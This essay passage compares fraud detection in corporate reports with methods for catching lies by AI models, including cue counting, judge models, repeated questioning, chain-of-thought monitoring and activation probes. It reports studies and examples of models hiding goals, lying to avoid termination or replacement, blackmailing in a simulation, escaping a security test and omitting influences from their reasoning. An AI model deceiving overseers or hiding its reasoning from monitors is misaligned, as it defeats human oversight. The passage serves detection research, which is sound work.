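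The sample was small. After matching fraudulent reports with others by year and industry, Craja and colleagues had 201 fraudulent reports and 962 others, or 17 percent fraudulent, and they divided them at random into training, validation and test sets. These were the best results for each kind of input:

| Input | Best AUC |
|---|---:|
| Nine summary measures of language | 0.77 |
| 47 financial variables | 0.86 |
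| Word frequencies | 0.88 |
| Full text, neural network | 0.91 |
| Full text and financial variables, neural network | 0.93 |

Here, text detected fraud better than financial numbers did for the same companies. Most of the advantage came from using the actual words instead of summary measures, and accounting for context added only 0.03. An alternative network built on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, scored only 0.77.

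The score of 0.91 probably does not measure skill at detecting deception. The random split did not keep a company's reports together, so two reports from a three-year fraud could be used for training and the third for testing. Craja and colleagues also listed the words that most often contributed to their classifiers' predictions of fraud. For a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, these included "aerospace", "pilotless" and "armourgroup", along with medical terms. "Pilotless" would hardly help to detect lies in general, but it could identify a drone maker whose other reports were in the training data. Matching by industry evidently did not stop the classifier from relying on such words.

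Oliveira chose a sample that should make it harder for the classifier to rely on the type of company. All 1,850 reports, filed between 1993 and 2014, came from companies that had misreported at least once, so the classifier had to separate a company's false reports from its other reports. Fraudulent reports made up 22 percent of the sample (414 reports). However, the reports were again split at random, with 65 percent for training, 15 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, so the same fraud could still appear in both the training and test sets.

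In the test, FinBERT, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT trained on financial text, did better than BERT. Its AUC was similar to that of simpler classifiers that used a newer OpenAI model's numerical summaries of the text, but it ranked more of the frauds near the top. Both BERT models accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, less than 5 percent of an average MD&A. Oliveira tried the opening and the ending separately and found the ending more informative.

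A classifier could also have gained an advantage by telling older reports from newer ones. The average MD&A in this sample roughly doubled in length between 2001 and 2004, after the Enron scandal and the stricter reporting law that followed, while the number of known frauds declined after 2003.

Today's language models can process an entire annual report, so the 512-token limit no longer matters. A bigger problem is that a model may recognize companies and have already learned from pretraining which ones had scandals, as with the earnings calls that Efe and colleagues tested. Using different companies in the training and test sets does not prevent this.

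### Models that use only the numbers

The value of adding text depends on how well a good model does without it. *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a model that Bao, Ke and colleagues built from 28 figures taken directly from companies' accounts, such as inventories and money owed by customers. The model combined many decision trees, each trained on a sample that randomly left out most of the honest companies so that the rare frauds would count for more. On reports for 2003 to 2008, its AUC was 0.725, compared with 0.672 for a logistic regression on 14 standard financial ratios.

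Bao and colleagues argued that this sets a higher standard for research on text, because text studies usually use the weaker kind of model as their baseline. That is a fair criticism of Brown and colleagues, whose financial model was also a logistic regression. Their combined model scored 0.75, above Bao and colleagues' 0.725, but the two studies covered different years and companies, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

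The new model's advantage looked even larger at the top of its ranking, where an investigator would start. Among the 1 percent of companies with the highest scores each year, it found 16 fraudulent company-years, compared with 9 for the logistic model. This result led to a long dispute.

The full data set covered 146,045 company-years, of which 964, or 0.7 percent, belonged to 413 AAER cases. To score 2003, for example, the researchers trained the model on 1991 to 2001 and left a gap of a year, since frauds take time to come to light. But a fraud can last longer than the gap and fall in both the training and test periods, in which case a flexible model may learn to recognise the company instead of the fraud. Bao and colleagues wrote that, to prevent this, they relabeled the training years of such cases as honest.

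*Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud* (Walker, 2021) found that this had not happened in every case. The program matched cases by an identification number, and 17 of the 413 cases had two numbers. For example, the SEC's case against Delphi, a car parts maker, covered 2000 to 2004. The earlier years had one number and the later years another, so the program treated them as separate frauds and left the training years labeled as fraudulent. The 17 cases accounted for 10 of the model's 16 successes. When Walker restored the original numbers, the successes fell to 9 and precision fell from 4.5 to 2.5 percent, slightly below the logistic model's 2.6 percent.

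Bao, Ke and colleagues told Walker that they gave a case two numbers when missing data left a gap in its years. In their formal reply, *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), they said they had re-examined the issue and found no evidence that it changed their conclusions. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, recounts that they also objected that Walker had not readjusted the number of trees after changing the training data.

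In 2022 they published a correction that acknowledged a coding error. The AUC fell only from 0.725 to 0.723 and stayed above the logistic model's. But their measure of how well the model ranked frauds within the top 1 percent fell by half, from 0.049 to 0.024, leaving it 13 percent below the logistic model's instead of 75 percent above. The corrected count of successes was 10 against 8. Gow concluded that the correction had overturned the central result and that the journal should retract the paper and perhaps replace it with a corrected version.

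On the corrected figures, the newer method still ranks companies better overall, but it is no longer much better at picking out the most suspicious ones. The text studies could have the same problem. Seventeen mislabeled cases produced most of the successes of a model with only 28 inputs, and a model trained on annual reports has thousands of words it could use to recognise a company.

### Trouble or lying?

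Even if researchers removed every repeated company, a text classifier might still succeed by detecting the circumstances in which companies cheat. Hoberg and Lewis studied them with a topic model on more than 68,000 annual observations from 1997 to 2010, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. They compared each company's MD&A with those of its peers, allowing for size, age and industry.

*Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?* (Wildy, 2017) reports that fraudulent companies wrote more than their peers about revenue growth but gave fewer details to explain it. They wrote less about whether they had enough cash, and their managers mentioned themselves less. Of the tenth of companies whose text looked most like fraud, 2.4 percent were fraudulent, compared with 0.4 percent of the tenth whose text looked least like it.

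Some of these patterns look like deception. Boasting about growth without explaining it is what one would expect from managers who had invented it, and Hoberg and Lewis also found that managers who manipulated expenses wrote an unusual amount about research and development costs. These findings are the best reason to think that the text of annual reports reveals something about intent. Other patterns have more ordinary explanations. Brown and colleagues found that misreporting companies wrote more about mergers and share issues, but an honest company that has just bought a rival also has to write about mergers.

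Zale's high scores came mainly from long passages about media and digital technology, which on closer reading were mostly about advertising. The false accounting was in advertising, but those passages may have been entirely true, and an honest jeweller that advertised as heavily would have received a similar score.

The model ranked Enron's 1999 report above 93 percent of that year's reports, largely because Enron was big and wrote far more than its peers about rising income. Enron ranked even higher the next year, and the same topic contributed most, but this time because Enron hardly mentioned rising income. Brown and colleagues suggest that its executives were drawing attention away from their invented profits. That is possible, but if writing either a lot or very little about a topic can count as evidence of fraud, almost any report could be explained as fraudulent after the fact. Several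 other topics also switched from predicting fraud to predicting honesty after about 2005, which would be odd if they were stable signs of lying.

Topics worked best on AAERs, where the evidence of intent is strongest. Larcker and Zakolyukina saw the same pattern in earnings calls and could reasonably take it as a sign that their model responded to deception. In annual reports, though, a model could also do better on AAERs partly by learning which companies the SEC investigates. Companies with AAERs were typically about twice as large as the others, and the SEC, which has limited resources, tends to pursue prominent cases.

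A classifier that picks up financial trouble rather than lying can still help an auditor decide whose accounts to examine first, since a company under pressure deserves a closer look whether or not anyone has lied yet. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular statement is a lie. If two companies each lose their largest customer, one might invent sales to cover the gap while the other reports the loss. Both will write about borrowing, cost cuts and new markets, so a classifier trained to separate frauds from healthy companies may flag both. To show that it detects lying, researchers would have to test it on pairs like this, in which both companies have the same trouble but only one lies about it.

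## The case for reading an AI model's text

AI researchers can set up the comparison that fraud researchers lack. They can give two copies of a model the same bad news, give only one a reason to hide it, and question both as often as they like. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering, and check an agent's report against the log of its actions. These advantages are the best argument that text is enough to catch deception, and they don't depend on models writing differently when they lie. If models do write differently, the cues from psychology might also help.

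### Do theories of human lying fit a model?

Much of the evidence on models' wording comes from games. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, about an invented crime. The researchers allowed one copy to deceive and told the other to be truthful. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who know each other and try to avoid suspicion, while the villagers try to vote them out. The study compared 1,394 remarks by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. Nobody checked which remarks were true, so the results describe how models talk in a deceptive role, where many of their statements are honest.

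| Feature | Deceptive copy in RogueAI | Wolves in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | In 30% of answers, against 17% | More |
| Certainty words | Not measured | More |
| References to oneself | Not measured | More |
| Aggressive words | Not measured | Fewer |
| Questions back to the questioner | 0.36 per answer, against 0.12 | Not measured |
| Length | 71 words, against 75 | Held constant |

The Werewolf differences were small. For certainty, the gap was less than one extra dictionary match per 1,000 words.

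The emotional account of lying requires something like fear of discovery. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found 171 patterns in the activations of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" and suppressing the one for "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22 to 72 percent, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero. So a state resembling desperation can change what a model does. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that this state is an emotion, because it does not narrow attention or speed up decisions as fear does in people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user.

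A lie detector needs only the effect on wording, but there is little evidence for that effect. The wolves' language was more emotionally intense by a dictionary count, but the difference disappeared without one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Human raters, however, found slightly more emotional emphasis in the wolves' remarks. In RogueAI, both copies were told in their instructions that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty. Because the honest copy faced the same threat as the deceptive one, the threat alone can't explain why their wording differed.

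The cognitive effort account fits AI models poorly. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, whether the word is true or invented, so there is no reason to expect a hard lie to disrupt its writing. Extra effort could still appear as longer reasoning before the answer. The closest evidence is a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that reasoning was longer when it left out a hint's influence on the answer than when it mentioned it. But leaving out an influence isn't the same as lying. Neither game tested the idea, because both studies looked only at what the players said openly. The deceptive copy's shorter answers in RogueAI could reflect a shortage of invented detail, or the fact that the honest copy had a true alibi to describe.

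Attempted control has the most support. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief about its user wrote in its reasoning, "I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output", a kind of decision few executives would put in writing. The wolves' behaviour also fits this account. They used fewer aggressive words, and human raters thought they over-explained and tried harder to seem fair and reliable. Cui and colleagues also chose 200 moments when a villager had spoken and had six models speak at the same point, either as a villager or as a wolf told to talk like a villager. The imitation villagers used more certainty words than the real ones, which suggests they overdid the imitation.

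The lack of conviction account assumes that honest speakers draw on experience and liars don't. But a model has no experience of Paris even when it describes the city truthfully. The contrast makes more sense for events in the model's own transcript, such as whether it ran a test. The extra hedging in both games is weaker support for the account than it seems, because in Werewolf the villagers are the ones who don't know who the wolves are, and a wolf that hedges is probably feigning doubt. The wolves also referred to themselves more, while all four accounts predict that liars will do so less. However, their mixture of certain and tentative words matches what Larcker and Zakolyukina found in chief financial officers.

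### Counting cues

A program can learn which cues signal deception even without a good theory of why they do. For each RogueAI session, Candussio and colleagues calculated how the two copies differed in average length, hedging, question marks and ellipses. A logistic regression on these differences picked the deceptive copy 75.6 percent of the time. The human players were right 56.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Simply choosing the copy that used fewer words was right 60.8 percent of the time.

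Players mostly looked for the wrong things. In 37 percent of sessions, the player accused a copy outright, and those players were right only about half the time. Asking both copies nearly the same questions did not clearly help either, although it should have made differences in style easier to notice.

This task was easier than judging an earnings call, because exactly one of the two speakers was deceptive and the other provided a baseline. The program's training and test data also came from the same three stories. A cue counter needs labeled examples from a similar model in a similar situation, and it would miss a deceptive model instructed to write at normal length and avoid hedging.

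A text classifier may also detect the speaker's role instead of deception, much as the annual-report classifiers detected types of company. In the game Werewolf, a classifier was 88.1 percent accurate at separating the wolves' side from ordinary villagers. But the same method was 89.8 percent accurate at separating villagers from honest players with special jobs, such as the seer.

### Asking another model to judge

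A text judge can follow an argument instead of counting words. Cui and colleagues showed five judges two labeled remarks from wolves and two from villagers in the game Werewolf, then asked which side had made a new remark. With equal numbers of wolves and villagers, the judges were right between 60.8 and 70.2 percent of the time. They saw each new remark on its own, so they couldn't compare a player's story with the rest of the game.

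Reading a full transcript doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a judge read whole games of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, and had more trouble identifying the deceivers when the players were models than when they were people. Judges can also be too trusting. Velutharambath and colleagues found that language models, including larger ones, called most human texts truthful.

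Judges do much better when they know the facts. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave a judge model the true fact in each scenario along with another model's response. The judge's verdicts matched a human rater's on 85 percent of responses for fabrication and 82 percent for omission. Some disagreements arose because the judge counted any missing detail as an omission, even one the user did not need to know.

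A software agent's log often contains the facts needed to check what the agent says. If the log shows three failed tests and the agent tells its user that everything passed, a judge can catch the false claim by comparing the two, without interpreting the agent's tone. An investor on ADM's earnings calls would have needed the company's internal sales contracts to make a similar check.

Misleading truths are harder to detect. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models playing 1,100 games of Among Us, another game with hidden enemies, deceived mainly by being evasive rather than making false statements. A judge that only looks for contradictions would miss most of this evasion. To catch it, a judge has to work out what an honest speaker would have mentioned, which requires knowing what the listener needed.

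A judge has nothing to check a model's statements against when the relevant fact is the model's own belief or goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. Without the models' reasoning, no judge could tell the two models apart by their denials.

### Asking follow-up questions

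A model can also answer further questions after a suspected lie. In 2023 Pacchiardi and colleagues tried questions that had nothing to do with it. Cooney and colleagues describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Collect conversations in which a model has lied and others in which it has been honest.
2. After each one, ask the same fixed set of yes-or-no questions. An invented example would be whether a tomato is a fruit.
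3. Record the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
4. Train a logistic regression to separate the lies from the honest answers using those probabilities.
5. After a new suspicious answer, ask the same questions and calculate a score.

The classifier looks for signs of lying in a model's answers to other questions, since having just lied may change those answers. It can be used when the truth of the original claim is unknown, which is an advantage over a judge that checks facts. It reached an AUC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. But it needs labeled lies for training, and it will miss lies that leave the model's other answers unchanged. It did little better than chance on the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie.

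A simpler method is to ask directly whether the last answer was truthful. A liar may say yes, but the probability behind the word can still differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this score as a baseline:

score = log(probability of admitting the lie) − log(probability of denying it)

Suppose a model says "yes, that was truthful" after both an honest answer and a lie. After the honest answer, it gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent and "no" 1 percent, for a score of −4.6. After the lie, the probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, for a score of −1.4, so the model is less firm when it has lied. If the developer doesn't reveal probabilities, an investigator can estimate them by asking the question many times. The method fails when the model is equally firm in both cases.

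### Reading the chain of thought

Like a company's internal e-mail, a chain of thought comes before the public statement and serves mainly to get the work done. ADM's internal messages about the rebate were more revealing than anything said on its earnings calls. A judge reading a model's reasoning looks for similar evidence, such as a plan to hide a fact or a remark saying that the user must not find out.

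A model's written reasoning is better evidence than e-mail in one respect, because a model working on a hard problem often needs to write out the intermediate steps, whereas an executive can plan a fraud without writing anything down. OpenAI has said that a monitor reading this reasoning would probably have caught its most serious known incident, in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that the monitor wasn't running at the time.

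But a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Researchers usually test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Using this test in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint's influence only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

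Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me: How Faithful Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Reasoning Models?*, ran the test on 12 models with public parameters. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases across models. The rate also varied by type of hint, falling to 53.9 percent for hints about the user's opinion. These figures are approximate, because three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same answers.

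The same experiments strongly support reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In a rough keyword count, Richard Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts, compared with 28.6 percent of their answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that in 55.4 percent of cases where models followed a misleading hint, they acknowledged it in their reasoning but not in their answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's final answers. In some examples, the model explained the influence in its reasoning but left the explanation out of its answer.

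Failing to mention a hint is also different from hiding a plan. A hint can nudge a model towards an answer without the model thinking about it, but a long deception requires the model to track what its listener knows and keep its story consistent. Some of that work is likely to appear in the reasoning. In an experiment that Richard Young cites, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A low average rate of acknowledging hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often the reasoning would reveal something dangerous.

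Still, a model's reasoning can leave out important influences even when no one has planted a hint. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model's knowledge of a real person called Wilson overrode what the user had asked for, and nothing in its reasoning showed this.

The newest models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman, who collected these statements, note that the statements rest mostly on the companies' private tests. Outsiders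 often can't check them because developers restrict access to the raw reasoning. Penalizing bad thoughts in training may also make monitoring harder by teaching a model to stop writing them down.

### Questioning a model again and again

An investigator can almost exactly repeat an earlier conversation with an AI model under a changed prompt. Restoring the conversation removes any memory of later questions, and the copy that receives the changed prompt is otherwise the same speaker. Nobody can return ADM's finance chief to the January 2023 earnings call and ask about the Nutrition segment again with the growth target removed.

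Asking a model the same question many times is useful because models usually choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two models a log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The models sometimes gave false answers even when they assigned the true answer a higher probability. In cases where the sampling method allowed a false answer, about one response in five was false. A single false answer may therefore be an accident, but a thousand answers show how often the model gives it and whether that rate changes with the circumstances.

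Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's computers, and a log in its transcript shows that last night's backup failed. If its manager asks whether the backup succeeded, "yes" would be a false answer. The investigator asks this question 1,000 times under each of four conditions.

| What the agent is told | False answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about consequences | 20 |
| The company will replace the agent if the backup failed | 310 |
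| The company will replace the agent whatever happened | 30 |
| The company will replace the agent if the backup failed, and the manager has already read the log | 40 |

With no incentive, the agent is right 98 percent of the time, so it can read the log. Adding the incentive raises the false answers by 29 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

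This gives a 95 percent interval of about 26 to 32 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. The mention of replacement can't explain it either, because the third condition also includes it and produces only 30 false answers. A simple reflex is unlikely too, because the false answers almost disappear in the last condition, where the agent has the same motive but can no longer mislead the manager.

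If ordinary mistakes stay at about 20 per 1,000, roughly 290 of the 310 false answers, or 94 percent, are due to the incentive. The experiment can't identify which 290. It also can't rule out that the agent is playing a part in what it takes to be a story. The result might depend on how the manager words the question, so an investigator should repeat the experiment with other wordings. Rewording the question nearly eliminated the effect in one of the models that Shkolnikov tested.

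Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same logic to define what a model believes. If it makes one statement under pressure and the opposite statement when only the pressure is removed, with no competing incentive, they count the second statement as its belief.

Copying a conversation also lets researchers ask questions that would reveal the test if one speaker heard them all. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly picked an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. After some preliminary questions, the researchers copied the conversation once for each remaining object and asked each copy whether the model had picked that object. An honest model should say yes in exactly one copy. Without a threat, none of the three models tested denied every object. When the instructions said that losing would mean termination, Gemini 2.5 Flash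 denied every object in 27 percent of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o still never did.

Such games can give misleading results if the model never chose a secret. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options silently and reply only "DONE". When asked later, the same model named different options in runs that had been identical up to the question, so it had no earlier choice to lie about. Marioriyad and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making the model write its choice in a separate field on every turn. The threat may still have worked as an instruction to win by any means, so the result is better evidence that the models will contradict themselves under pressure than that they fear termination.

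Changing the incentive does not help if a model has been trained to deny something under all circumstances. An investigator can instead compare the model's statements with its behavior. Cooney and colleagues' model, for example, produced French translations that contradicted its denials. As a baseline, the researchers also asked it questions that did not involve its secret, such as the user's age. A hidden belief that affects a model's work often enough should show up in such comparisons, but one that affects it only in a rare situation could be missed unless an investigator happens to test that situation.

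## The case for reading an AI model's internal states

When a model says "I do not know the answer", the sentence is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. The words are the same in both cases. The argument for looking inside the model starts from sentences like this one:

1. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false.
2. The words of a statement show what the speaker said, not what the speaker believes.
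3. If a lie and an honest answer use the same words, only something beyond those words can separate them.
4. A model's activations carry information about what it believes, and a detector can read it.
5. So activations can expose lies that the words alone cannot.

A detector based on this argument would probably not flag statements that are true but misleading, such as Mary's remark about Valentino. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this limit and look only for statements that a model believes are false.

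The point about identical words is true but narrow, because a monitor can usually examine more than one sentence, such as an agent's log, a chain of thought or the answers to follow-up questions. Reading activations becomes necessary only when all of these fail. That is most likely when the relevant fact is about the model itself, such as a hidden goal or whether it knows an answer, and the model does not write it down.

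### Does a model have beliefs to read?

A lie detector needs only an internal state that tracks what the model treats as true, even while the model says something else. The model does not need to have beliefs in any deep sense. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore use working criteria. They count a statement as believed if the model says it once the pressure to lie is removed, if the conversation has clearly established it, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

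One of their experiments suggests that such states exist but can change with the situation. They trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, an invented company, and to deny having this goal. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. A probe set to flag 2 percent of the model's honest denials of other goals caught 94 percent of its false denials to business customers. It flagged only 2 percent of the denials when free customers asked about the Bird Labs goal. Perhaps the model "believes" that it has no such goal while it is dealing with a free customer. If so, finding no lie in one setting is weak evidence of what the same model would believe in another.

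The researchers ran similar tests on eight models trained to hide something, after removing the models' reasoning. One of their best probes had a median AUC of 0.908. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and scoring the probabilities behind its reply, produced a median of 0.913. The models' internal states did contain information about belief, but on these models an investigator could usually get it without a probe.

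A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, either. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise true answers, using only cases in which the model answers truthfully. The true answer is then always the one the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to predict what the model will say instead of what is true. If it does, it will rank the answers backwards when the model lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained this way had AUCs near zero at the model's last layer, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases had AUCs of 1.

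### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 and that many of these studies use, the list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest way to build one works like this:

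1. Collect honest and deceptive answers, ideally in pairs that differ in little else. Researchers often give the model the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive.
2. Record the activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
3. Average the results over all the deceptive answers, and separately over all the honest ones.
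4. Subtract the honest average from the deceptive average. The difference is a direction, a list of numbers that points from honest answers towards deceptive ones.
5. Score a new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction.
6. Choose a threshold, for example one that flags 1 percent of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, use this formula:

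d = average of deceptive answers − average of honest answers

score = (z · d) / ‖d‖

Here z is the new answer's averaged activations. The dot product z · d multiplies the matching numbers in z and d and adds up the results. Dividing by ‖d‖, the length of d, stops the scale of d from affecting the score.

In an invented example with only two activations, the honest answers average (2, 2) and the deceptive ones average (5, 6). The direction d is therefore (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A new answer has activations of (4, 5), so its score is:

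(4 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 6.4

The average honest answer scores 2.8 on the same scale, and the average deceptive answer scores 7.8. If 99 percent of ordinary answers score below 6, the probe flags the new answer.

Logistic regression, which Larcker and Zakolyukina used to weight their word counts, can also set the probe's weights. Either way, running the probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

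### How well probes detect instructed lies

The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every token of a statement except the last five, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). On deceptive scenarios outside the training data, the probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The team reported a true positive rate of at least 96 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

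In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reported a problem with the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should come from the averages for honest answers. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and took their 99th percentile. Pooling gives longer answers more weight, and the resulting threshold was too lenient. Correcting it lowered the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 percent.

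The correction does not affect the AUC, which uses no threshold. Catching 73 percent of lies at that false positive rate would still be far better than anything fraud researchers have achieved with executives' words. But the model was lying because of its instructions, and the 1 percent applies only to answers to ordinary requests. Honest answers given under pressure could set off more false alarms.

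Cooney and colleagues also tested probes and a text judge on the same lies. They prompted more than 30 models to answer trivia questions honestly or deceptively. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw each conversation, including any chain of thought, but not the instructions. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Chain of thought | Text judge | Probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 0.52 | 0.77 |
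| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GLM 5.1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Without reasoning to read, the judge did little better than guessing, probably because a wrong answer to a trivia question looks the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. The probe still worked, just as the argument for internal states predicts. With reasoning to read, though, the judge beat the probe. So the value of probes depends heavily on whether models keep writing their reasoning down. (On models that the researchers had trained to lie, this probe fell almost to chance.)

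Probes seem to work better on more capable models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and counted arguments for wrong answers as deceptive. Their probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70 to 80 percent accurate on models with at least 7 billion, and more than 90 percent accurate on a version trained to reason. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model.

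One explanation is that larger models represent the difference between true and false more clearly, but they also followed the instructions better. A check classified 66.5 percent of the responses from the smallest standard model as deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent for the largest. The researchers filtered the arguments for this reason, though that may not have removed the difference completely. They also doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception. A probe could succeed by recognising that an argument is false or weak.

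Boxo and colleagues then checked how many directions carried the signal. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until no useful signal remained. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones. A model therefore seems unlikely to have a single "lie direction". Many of the directions may be related to lying, while others may differ between the two sets of arguments for unrelated reasons.

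### One sentence, sometimes a lie

Al Zami and colleagues tested the argument for internal states directly by holding the words of the answer fixed. Their data came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of models' lies and honest answers. In one part, models must say whether they know the answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. A denial counts as a lie if the model has already shown that it knows the answer.

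On the full set of replies, a detector can score well without detecting lies, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies denied knowledge, while most of its honest answers claimed it. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916. The researchers therefore kept only the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, that left 78 lies and 112 honest answers.

They compared several detectors:

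- An ordinary probe, trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or to deceive.
- A persona direction, which is the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower.
- A knowledge direction, built without using any of the model's own lies. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets and subtracted the average activations. Because the replies were identical, their wording could not produce the direction.

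The fixed reply still followed different questions, and the questions that led to lies might differ from the others in subject or difficulty. To allow for this, Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions. A detector had to score above the middle 95 percent of their scores. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Lies / honest answers | Top of random range | Ordinary probe | Persona direction | Knowledge direction |
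|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.584 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.622 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

(The researchers had to reconstruct the sets for Qwen and Gemma from raw files, and Gemma's replies shared only their opening sentence.)

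The random range for Llama reached 0.733, so an AUC of 0.72 on that model is no evidence that a detector works, though it would look respectable on its own. The knowledge direction beat the random range clearly on Mistral and by a smaller margin on Llama, where the ordinary probe did about as well. On Qwen it beat the range so narrowly that chance could explain the result. On Gemma it did not beat the range, though 34 lies are too few to settle much. The persona direction in the table never clearly beat the range, but a version built from fewer characters did on Mistral, with an AUC of 0.784.

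This supports the claim that activations can contain information about a lie that the words do not. It is weaker evidence that the detector reads what the model knows, because questions that nobody can answer also differ from ordinary ones in topic and form. A text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95 percent of the time. A second, more closely matched set of questions produced almost the same direction, but a text classifier could still separate those 86 percent of the time. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their result is consistent with reading the model's knowledge but does not establish it.

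It is also easier for a detector to rank lies above honest answers than to catch lies with few false alarms. For each model, the researchers set cutoffs that flagged 1 percent of honest answers across all of its datasets in the benchmark. At those cutoffs, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model. The best caught 47 percent on Llama, 43 percent on Gemma, 23 percent on Mistral and 3 percent on Qwen.

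One ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.936 on the full set of Llama's replies to the hazardous questions, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's standard threshold, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions. The probe generally gave the lies higher scores than the honest replies, but both sets fell below the threshold.

### Probes that track wording, and "deception" features that stay silent

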